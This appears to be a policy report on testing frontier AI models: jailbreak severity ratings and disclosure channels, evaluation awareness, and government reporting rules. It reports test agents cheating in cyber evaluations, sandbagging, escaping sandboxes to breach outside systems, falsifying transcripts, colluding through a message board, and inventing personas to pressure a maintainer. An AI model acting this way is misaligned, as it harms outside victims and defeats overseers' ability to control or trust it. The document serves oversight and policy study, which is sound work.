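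Single scores have a poor record in computer security. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS severity scores and now uses a decision process called SSVC, as Resilient Cyber points out. The newsletter argues that a jailbreak scale would probably have the same trouble because it leaves out the setting. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot can do much less damage than a jailbroken agent with control of a company's servers, even if the technique is identical. This objection is strong for a company assessing its own exposure, but weaker for a government worried about criminals using a model against others, because the criminals choose the setting themselves.

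Resilient Cyber also objects that the scale would be owned by the companies whose models it rates. It prefers a neutral home such as OWASP, a security organisation that is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in recommending it, but the developers do have a conflict of interest, because rating a jailbreak as critical invites bad publicity and perhaps government action. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported another CVSS-style proposal, which rates capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. It came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, so the same objection applies.

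0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an older score from a programme that pays for jailbreaks, rates a technique from 0 to 10 partly by how many models and vendors it affects. Anthropic's CJS leaves this out. Its breadth axis counts tasks and targets, so a jailbreak that works on five companies' models could get the same score as one that works only on Fable 5. The finder may be the only person who knows that it also works on the other four companies' models.

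### Where to report a jailbreak

A person who finds a security flaw in the booking package can report it to the vendor, or to CERT/CC if the vendor doesn't answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both tried to report jailbreaks, and they argue that no reliable equivalent of this process exists for them. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI.

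Research in August 2026 found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or had no such programme. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply. His report was about as serious as a jailbreak report can be, though one case can't show how the company treats reports in general.

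Google says it leaves jailbreaks out because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It refers people to the feedback buttons in its products instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they could mark a single answer as unsafe but couldn't explain the method behind it, and they got no acknowledgement. Google has a point, since no patch will remove the underlying weakness, but a developer can still block a particular technique, and can do so sooner if somebody explains how it works. Security teams likewise kept accepting reports of attacks on processors even though Spectre had no general fix.

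The existing routes for reporting jailbreaks come with conditions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that obtains detailed answers about biological threats. Participants apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and use a free copy of the protected model. They may not reveal any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, "even resolved ones", and the company decides the reward under an internal marking scheme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI's programme also puts all prompts, answers and findings under a confidentiality agreement. They say that someone whom the programmes reject, or who won't sign, has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak related to biological weapons. That is slightly too strong for Anthropic, whose ordinary security bounty excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them, though this offers far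 less than a process with deadlines would.

The agreements make it especially hard to warn other companies. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers ordinary flaws in its computer systems, Anthropic asks finders to send a separate report to every organisation with the same vulnerability. A bounty hunter whose jailbreak works on three companies' models would apparently need Anthropic's permission to warn the other two. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing but is more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. They attribute the difference to outside pressure after the June order, since the danger of biological weapons is hardly smaller than that of cyberattacks.

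Confidentiality agreements have also spread through bug bounty programmes in computer security. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

The case for secrecy is still stronger for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Coordinated disclosure assumes that a repair will make publication reasonably safe, but if variants of a patched jailbreak still work, the published prompt helps attackers find them. Customers also benefit less from publication, because they don't have to install anything when the developer updates its own classifier. Other developers still need the warning, though, and outsiders need some way to judge how quickly companies act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's compromise would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers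 describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and tell governments and other affected developers. This seems to preserve most of what secrecy protects. Sinha and colleagues likewise expect unpatchable flaws to need longer timetables and involve more parties.

A finding that one developer puts in its top severity category may barely interest another, and researchers can't effectively dispute a rating when the criteria are hidden. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, says that developers contest its severity ratings and alone decide the timetable for repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published criteria and a right of appeal to an independent expert. A developer's leaders could overrule the expert, but the company would have to include each such decision in public statistics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that fear of lawsuits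 discourages companies from acknowledging reports, because a written record could later help prove negligence. That is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether a company is silent for that reason or because its safety team is overworked.

### The first shared channels

Developers already have one private channel for sharing information with each other. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025 and a progress report from February 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum's members to publish how much they use the channel. For reports from outsiders, they propose an independent clearing house that would accept jailbreaks all year, grade them on one scale, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, the clearing house would help the finder publish and would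 pay them a reward funded by the developers. It would also publish how long each company took to fix its model.

A small part of this now exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that a group from six American universities, including MIT and Carnegie Mellon, released FLARE-AI in July 2026. This open-source tool sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. Someone who finds a flaw no longer needs a personal contact at each company, and one report can reach several developers. The project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

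A complaint from December shows why that dependence matters. *Anthropic* (iGuRu.gr, 2026), a Greek news story, reports a researcher's claim that Anthropic leaves reports of its mistakes unanswered and that one jailbreak still works. He had described several ways past the company's safeguards in July, together with colleagues from the CERT division at Carnegie Mellon, the home of CERT/CC. If his account is right, even a researcher working with experienced coordinators could not get a reply or a repair.

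## When the model reacts to the test or breaks out of it

Safeguard tests, repairs and severity ratings depend on a model behaving the same way under test as in use. The hospital could take this for granted with its booking site, because only its staff could react to the test. But an AI model reads everything the tester sends, and a made-up company or a conveniently exposed password can show it that it is being tested.

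Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. It matters most in behaviour tests, because a model might follow the rules only when it thinks it is being watched. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. It matters most in capability tests, because a model that hides a dangerous skill could score below the threshold for extra safeguards.

### How often models notice a test

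Testers usually look for signs that a model is aware of being tested in the reasoning it writes before it acts. Apollo Research, a safety lab, did this when it tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days, and OpenAI published the results in the model's system card. Apollo put Astra in six simulated situations that gave it a chance to deceive or sabotage. At a high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 percent. Astra rarely misbehaved, but Apollo concluded that this was not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because test awareness was so high and the testing period so short.

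OpenAI also measured awareness in more ordinary work. It took 54,218 past internal coding tasks, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra write a new one while another model imitated the computer's responses. Awareness appeared in 9.6 percent of Astra's runs and 2.8 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The rate in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models, was 0.76 percent.

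In these replays, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, such as deleting data without permission, about 53 percent fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, the difference was about 57 percent, so Astra's better conduct doesn't seem to come from the cases where it noticed it was being tested. This is fairly good evidence, but it covers only awareness that the models wrote down.

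Written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence of what a model is thinking. Astra tends to write less of it than Sol does and has much more control over it. In one comparison of reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about its form, such as avoiding certain words, 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol. Astra mentions tests more often even though it writes less, so the increase in awareness is probably real, but the text doesn't show how much more awareness goes unwritten.

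Anthropic searched Claude Mythos Preview's internal computations for patterns associated with recognising a test, to find cases where the model showed awareness of being tested without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that work, reports this unwritten awareness in about 29 percent of the test scenarios. When the researchers suppressed such patterns and ran tests again, the model became more willing to cooperate with people who wanted to misuse it, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Even then, it misbehaved less than two older Claude models did in their normal state.

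This experiment is better evidence than the replays on whether awareness changes behaviour, because the researchers altered the awareness directly. Suppressing a pattern may also disturb other processing in the model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But some of the model's good conduct in misuse tests probably depended on recognising that they were tests.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 seem to have a milder form of the problem. According to Digital Applied (2026), a digest of their system card, the model had a hidden awareness of being graded in about 24 percent of training episodes in certain coding exercises. This awareness affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself.

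### Doing badly on purpose

OpenAI told Astra to underperform deliberately, or sandbag, in some tests without being noticed, and Astra got past monitors designed to catch that. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI as admitting that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he is very worried that Astra already sandbags on safety work it doesn't like.

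OpenAI's result shows that the model can sandbag when told to, not that it does so unprompted. UK AISI looked for unprompted sabotage by Astra in simulated AI safety research and found none. Apollo found something close to this in GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified data in 36 of 100 runs of a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. Falsifying data differs from failing a test on purpose, but it makes the worry about sandbagging less speculative.

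A low capability score can therefore have three causes: the model lacks the skill, the testers did too little to draw it out, or the model held back. A high score is easier to trust, unless the model cheated.

### Five models that cheated

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined how often models cheat in the institute's cyber capability tests. In these tests, the model has to capture a flag while staying within a set scope and following set rules. The institute counted as cheating any action that the model took outside the scope or against the rules as a shortcut to the flag. It didn't prompt any model to cheat.

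Another language model read the full record of each run, including the reasoning, and marked the actions that counted as cheating. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples they had found by hand. It may still have missed some cases, so the rates are minimums.

All five models tried to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates, over 475 runs each, of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. With that many runs, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could be. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, and AISI suspects that training details matter more than ability.

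Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked machines that were not the target, including the one they were running on, or probed the testing software for the answer. On one task that staff had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

When the institute asked the models about their conduct, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said it was allowed, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

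Testers can correct for cheating if they find it. The institute's staff read the transcripts behind its published scores by hand, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheat has inflated any of those scores. CAISI has also found agents cheating, and built a tool to search its old transcripts for more cases. Reviewing transcripts takes time, and testers often have only days before a release.

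### The breach of Hugging Face

The same July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI was running ExploitGym with reduced safeguards. ExploitGym is a set of 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found unknown flaws in OpenAI's systems, got online and obtained some private data from Hugging Face's servers.

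OpenAI let three outsiders investigate for six days: Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 percent were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

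Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Many of them could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had got them. OpenAI says its version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) had said the models were looking for the solutions to the exercises.

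The agents had been told to use only one intended flaw in each exercise, and many recognised that they were going beyond this. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to restrain the others.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and, according to The Decoder, had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. In late May, an internal OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

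The agents being tested could also edit the record of the test, which in penetration testing is the basis for the repair and the retest. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified what the computer appeared to return. All the cases they found were obvious, small-scale trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that it could have misled them.

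### Two more disclosures

The breach prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

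The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real in all four of its runs and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. It published the package, and fifteen real systems ran it. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

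Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. That is fair for the model that stopped, and perhaps for Mythos 5, since Anthropic had given both false information. It's less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had enough information to stop. Anthropic later raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the recent incidents in cyber tests.

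UK AISI had its own incident on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

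Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such actions, but this is weak evidence of how often the model would take them elsewhere. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. A faulty prompt also led some agents to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits, although others exceeded those limits even with correct instructions.

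Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' products. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face case, because the victim reported the attack first, or with the UK AISI case, because the institute has no model to sell.

### Rules of engagement for a model

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but the agents got through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
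| What the models were told | Use only the intended flaw | This is a simulation without internet access | Nothing specific about what they must not do online |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a review up to three months later | The institute's security team, from unusual traffic |

In a penetration test, the rules of engagement bind a person who has signed them and could be prosecuted for ignoring them. In these tests, the model was both the system being tested and the attacker, and it knew the rules only from its prompt. None of the outsiders had agreed to take part, which is the same reason our hospital had to exclude the company that sends its text messages. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that the law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

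Clear instructions do help. UK AISI later gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a fully simulated environment that appeared to have internet access. OpenAI's system card reports that the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and at the lower rate, ten thousand runs would still produce about 40 such attacks.

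The same result is a reason for caution about Astra's perfect score on the planted flag, a test OpenAI designed in response to the Hugging Face incident. Astra did go out of bounds in UK AISI's test, which posed a similar temptation in a different setting. But it often suspected that this environment was simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that affected its actions. Awareness of a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the model attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake.

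An exclude list for a model has to be built into the network as well as written in the prompt. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is adding monitors that can block an action while a test is running. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that detection after the fact would not be enough. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false. This rule is much like the clause in a penetration tester's contract on when testing must stop.

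### Insiders and malware

Security professionals could reply that they have long dealt with targets that react to being tested. A dishonest employee behaves well while the auditors are in the building. Some malicious software checks whether it is running on an analyst's isolated machine and, if so, does nothing. Analysts respond by making the machine look as if somebody uses it, running the program for longer, and recording its activity from outside the machine.

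Investigators of employees also face targets that react to being tested, and several of their methods carry over to AI. Testers can keep their logs where the model can't reach them. They can replay real work, as OpenAI did, which is the nearest thing to an unannounced test. They can also plant bait, though a model may recognise it. AI testers have one advantage over these investigators, because they can run the same model a thousand times and change one sentence of its instructions between runs. UK AISI's comparison of two sets of instructions depended on this.

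An analyst can often take a malicious program apart, find the instruction that checks whether it is running on an isolated machine, and force the program to act as if it isn't. A model has no single instruction like that. Anthropic has tried to get the same effect by suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested, but this method is much less precise.

Containment is harder too. A capability test needs the model's best effort, often with the tools a real attacker would have, and UK AISI left internet access open for that reason. Sealing the environment protects outsiders but can make it easier for the model to recognise the test. Testers can reduce this conflict in capability tests by sealing the environment and telling the model it is being tested, because a model that is already trying its best doesn't need to believe the task is real. Behaviour tests do have to look real, but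 testers can use simulated tools that don't reach anyone outside. A capability test will still fail if the model deliberately underperforms, and a behaviour test will fail if the model recognises the simulation.

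## What governments are told today

Governments learn most of what they know about frontier model testing because developers agree to tell them. The few legal duties that exist mostly concern something other than test results. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each published an account of what their test agents had done to outsiders, though no law clearly required it.

A government can learn about an AI model in four ways, which are easy to confuse. The developer can hand over its test results, give the government access to the model, report incidents, or publish a summary of its testing. The hospital's equivalents would be sending its penetration testers' report to the health ministry, letting the ministry's own testers attack the booking site, notifying a regulator after a thief had taken patient records, and posting a statement on its website about how it tests its systems. A ministry that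 saw only that statement would probably never hear about the faulty reference box.

### The order that asked for results

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies that trained the largest models, those using more than 10^26 computing operations in training, to give the US federal government the results of their red-team tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later.

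The order's reporting duty has ended, and no federal arrangement since then has required developers to hand over their red-team findings. Most state bills still use the order's threshold to decide which models to cover, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank.

### Access by agreement

CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department, tests AI models under agreements with individual developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI since May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, the companies can withdraw at any time. CAISI has no subpoena power and cannot delay or block a release. A company that found a dangerous ability in its own model could legally release the model without submitting it for testing.

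These agreements give CAISI's staff access to run their own tests, but developers can choose whether to share the results of theirs. The public may see neither set of results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

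On 2 June 2026, President Trump added a second voluntary route with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order covers hacking but not biology. It requires several agencies to develop a classified benchmark, or set of tests, to measure a model's cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't set the threshold.

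A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. Since partners normally get a model before the public does, officials could see it well over a month before its general release. But a developer that offered only two days of access would still comply with the order.

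Under a clause in the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. But the clause doesn't mention reporting, and an executive order can't stop Congress from legislating.

Red-team results could still reach officials through this route. The Congressional Research Service says companies taking part may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results. It also says the scheme could miss a danger if a major developer declines to join, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short.

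The order also set up a clearinghouse that checks reported software vulnerabilities and coordinates their repair. The order gives the clearinghouse no role in handling jailbreaks, so it does not help people who find them.

The administration finished designing the tests by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but the official who announced this did not immediately explain how the government would report results or which metrics it would use (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). The government has a good reason to keep a classified benchmark's questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass. That is a weaker reason to withhold a model's results, and the order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

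The federal government can also demand documents under older laws. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is compulsory, unlike anything CAISI can send, but the FTC uses it to investigate whether a company has deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. An agency has to suspect a problem before issuing one, so subpoenas are a poor way to learn about an unannounced model.

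### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have gone further than the federal government. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted oversight laws for frontier AI. These laws rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

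The law largely lets developers decide what these documents contain. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) wrote that the bill sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with such risks. A company with a weak testing programme can comply by describing it accurately. In July 2025 the legislature added a requirement to use an outside evaluator, then removed it. The final law only requires developers to disclose whether they used one.

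The rules on incidents are more definite. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the law, as CounselStack reproduces it, the report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents.

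Under SB 53, large developers also confidentially send the same office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are the closest the state comes to receiving test results, but they contain only the developer's conclusions, and the company keeps the results behind them. A large developer that breaks the law can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

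New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature later brought it much closer to California's law, and the main remaining difference is that New York requires faster reporting, with a 72-hour deadline for critical safety incidents. The deadline for imminent danger is 24 hours, as in California. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York dropped a requirement for outside evaluation while the bill was under discussion, but Illinois kept one in its law, SB 315.

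Outsiders can't easily tell which models these laws cover, because developers seldom publish how much computation they used in training. In May 2026, CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI and found only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. None came from Anthropic or Google. The count is probably too low for the models of late 2026.

The reports may also go to the wrong agency. California's emergency office mostly prepares for earthquakes and fires, and the expertise to judge a report about a model's hacking skill is largely in Washington and London. Yet some of the state laws restrict officials from passing on what they learn about internal use, as Arnold and Llerena point out, so a state could hold a warning that CAISI never receives.

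### The FRONTIER bill

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive developers' reports. Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have some duties. "Large" developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, would have more, and "very large" developers, which have spent at least $10 billion, would have the most. Both categories also have revenue tests.

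Under the bill, a developer would have to publish a report by the time it released a model, including each assessment of catastrophic risk and its results. It could black out trade secrets or details that might endanger the public, but would then have to send the Under Secretary a complete copy. This requirement is the closest in the bill to the old duty under Order 14110. If a developer released a model confidentially for security reasons, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, it could postpone publication but would still have to send the Under Secretary the report.

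However, the government would get these results only when a developer releases a model. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its behaviour tests, so no report on it would have been due. Large developers would also have to summarise the catastrophic risks of using their models internally every three months. The summary might mention a cancelled model that staff had been using, but a company could reasonably decide that faults like Astra's did not put 50 lives at risk.

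The bill requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of having good grounds to believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Each violation of the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million per day.

The bill would give access to models to federally licensed private organisations, not to government testers. Very large developers would have to hire these organisations, which could see unredacted records and would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, an organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then restrict the model by emergency order, at first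 for up to 45 days.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects, and the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could ask to receive the federal reports instead. California would lose its own law but could get fuller information than that law provides.

None of this is in force. In September, the legislative tracking site LegiScan still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor, so at least eleven other AI measures may have been waiting for a vote. On 19 November, three members of the House announced another proposal in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*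 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), but it was an outline, not yet a bill. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though a new Congress could take up the same text and start again.

### The European Union

The European Union has the only binding rules in this comparison that cover both test results and access. The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European AI Office can also designate smaller models. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to document that testing. Developers must also reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

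The article is short and leaves most of the practical detail to the Code of Practice, a document that developers can sign to show how they will comply. A signatory sends the AI Office a model report, normally by the time it puts the model on the European market. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and describes the evaluations behind that judgement, including outside evaluators' reports where they exist. A government is more likely to learn how a safeguard test went from this report than from any other document in this section, though the public gets at most a summary.

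The Code also requires developers to get an outside evaluation unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find suitable experts. Companies objected that the requirement went beyond the Act even with these exceptions.

CSIS lists the Code's reporting deadlines as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A single death is therefore reportable in Europe, while the American definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. New York's 72-hour deadline, however, is shorter than most of the European ones.

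The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require the developer to reduce a risk. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. At the FRONTIER bill's rate of $1 million a day, a single violation would have to continue for well over a year and a half to reach that amount. California's penalty is far smaller.

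### London has to wait

UK AISI, like CAISI, relies on developers' consent, which they may refuse. Developers have often been the ones to make the institute's findings public, publishing them in system cards alongside their own results.

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Neither company had responded to Kelly's request for confirmation when the story appeared.

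A request to wait is milder than a ban, and American officials understandably want to see American models first. Testing second does not always mean losing the chance to test, since OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released earlier the same month, included results from UK AISI. But the institute had only a few days with Fable 5's launch safeguards before that model's release, and waiting for another tester to finish can use up that little time. Britain has no legal right to the models, so it has no legal basis for objecting.

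### When the harm happens during a test

The Hugging Face breach is a hard case for all these rules, because it happened during internal testing and mostly involved an unreleased model. CAISI's agreements and Order 14409 are voluntary and concern access, so they would not have required a report.

The California, New York and Illinois laws use the same four-category definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena explain that three categories require actual harm, at least bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

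When Arnold and Llerena wrote about the case in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Wijk and colleagues later found crude falsified transcripts, which make deception easier to argue. The condition about testing is probably met as well, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill and did not intend to provoke an attack on another company. The last condition is harder to show, because a lawyer for the developer could argue that a theft of some private data falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The company is the first to weigh that argument, since it decides whether to report.

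Arnold and Llerena object that officials need a report to find out whether the risk has increased. They would make developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the danger, such as an unexpected event or a security failure. That is a better test for a duty that takes so little work to fulfil, though "unexpected" would also need a definition. Even if the existing laws did apply, a date and a short statement would leave out much of what outsiders wanted to know in July, including how strong the sealed environment was and how long OpenAI took to notice the escape.

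The FRONTIER bill would probably have covered the breach. Three of its four kinds of incident require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, and one of those three is "loss of control" of a model. The bill's sponsors had the case in mind, since a statement in a press release from Rep. Trahan's office called a recent escape from a test environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that it was able to switch the agents off throughout, and Anthropic that its models had only attacked the targets it gave them.

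The 72-hour deadline also starts only when the developer learns of an incident. Anthropic took up to three months to discover its own incidents, and would still have had 72 hours from then to report them. A company with poor monitoring could report very late without breaking the rule.

UK AISI's incident raises a different problem because a government body was running the tests. One agent hid what it had done, but it was deceiving members of the public, and the state laws address deception of the developer. The FRONTIER bill covers incidents involving a developer's model without specifying who must be running it, so Anthropic might have had to report what Mythos 5 did in London once Anthropic learned of it.

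Another House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would cover near misses in which only luck, or somebody other than the developer, prevented serious harm to national security or public safety. The maintainer who refused the agent's malicious code in UK AISI's incident was such a person, though an attack on one software project might not be serious enough to count. The bill would also let the Secretary add dangerous capabilities to the list, so a developer might have to report a test result before anything went wrong.

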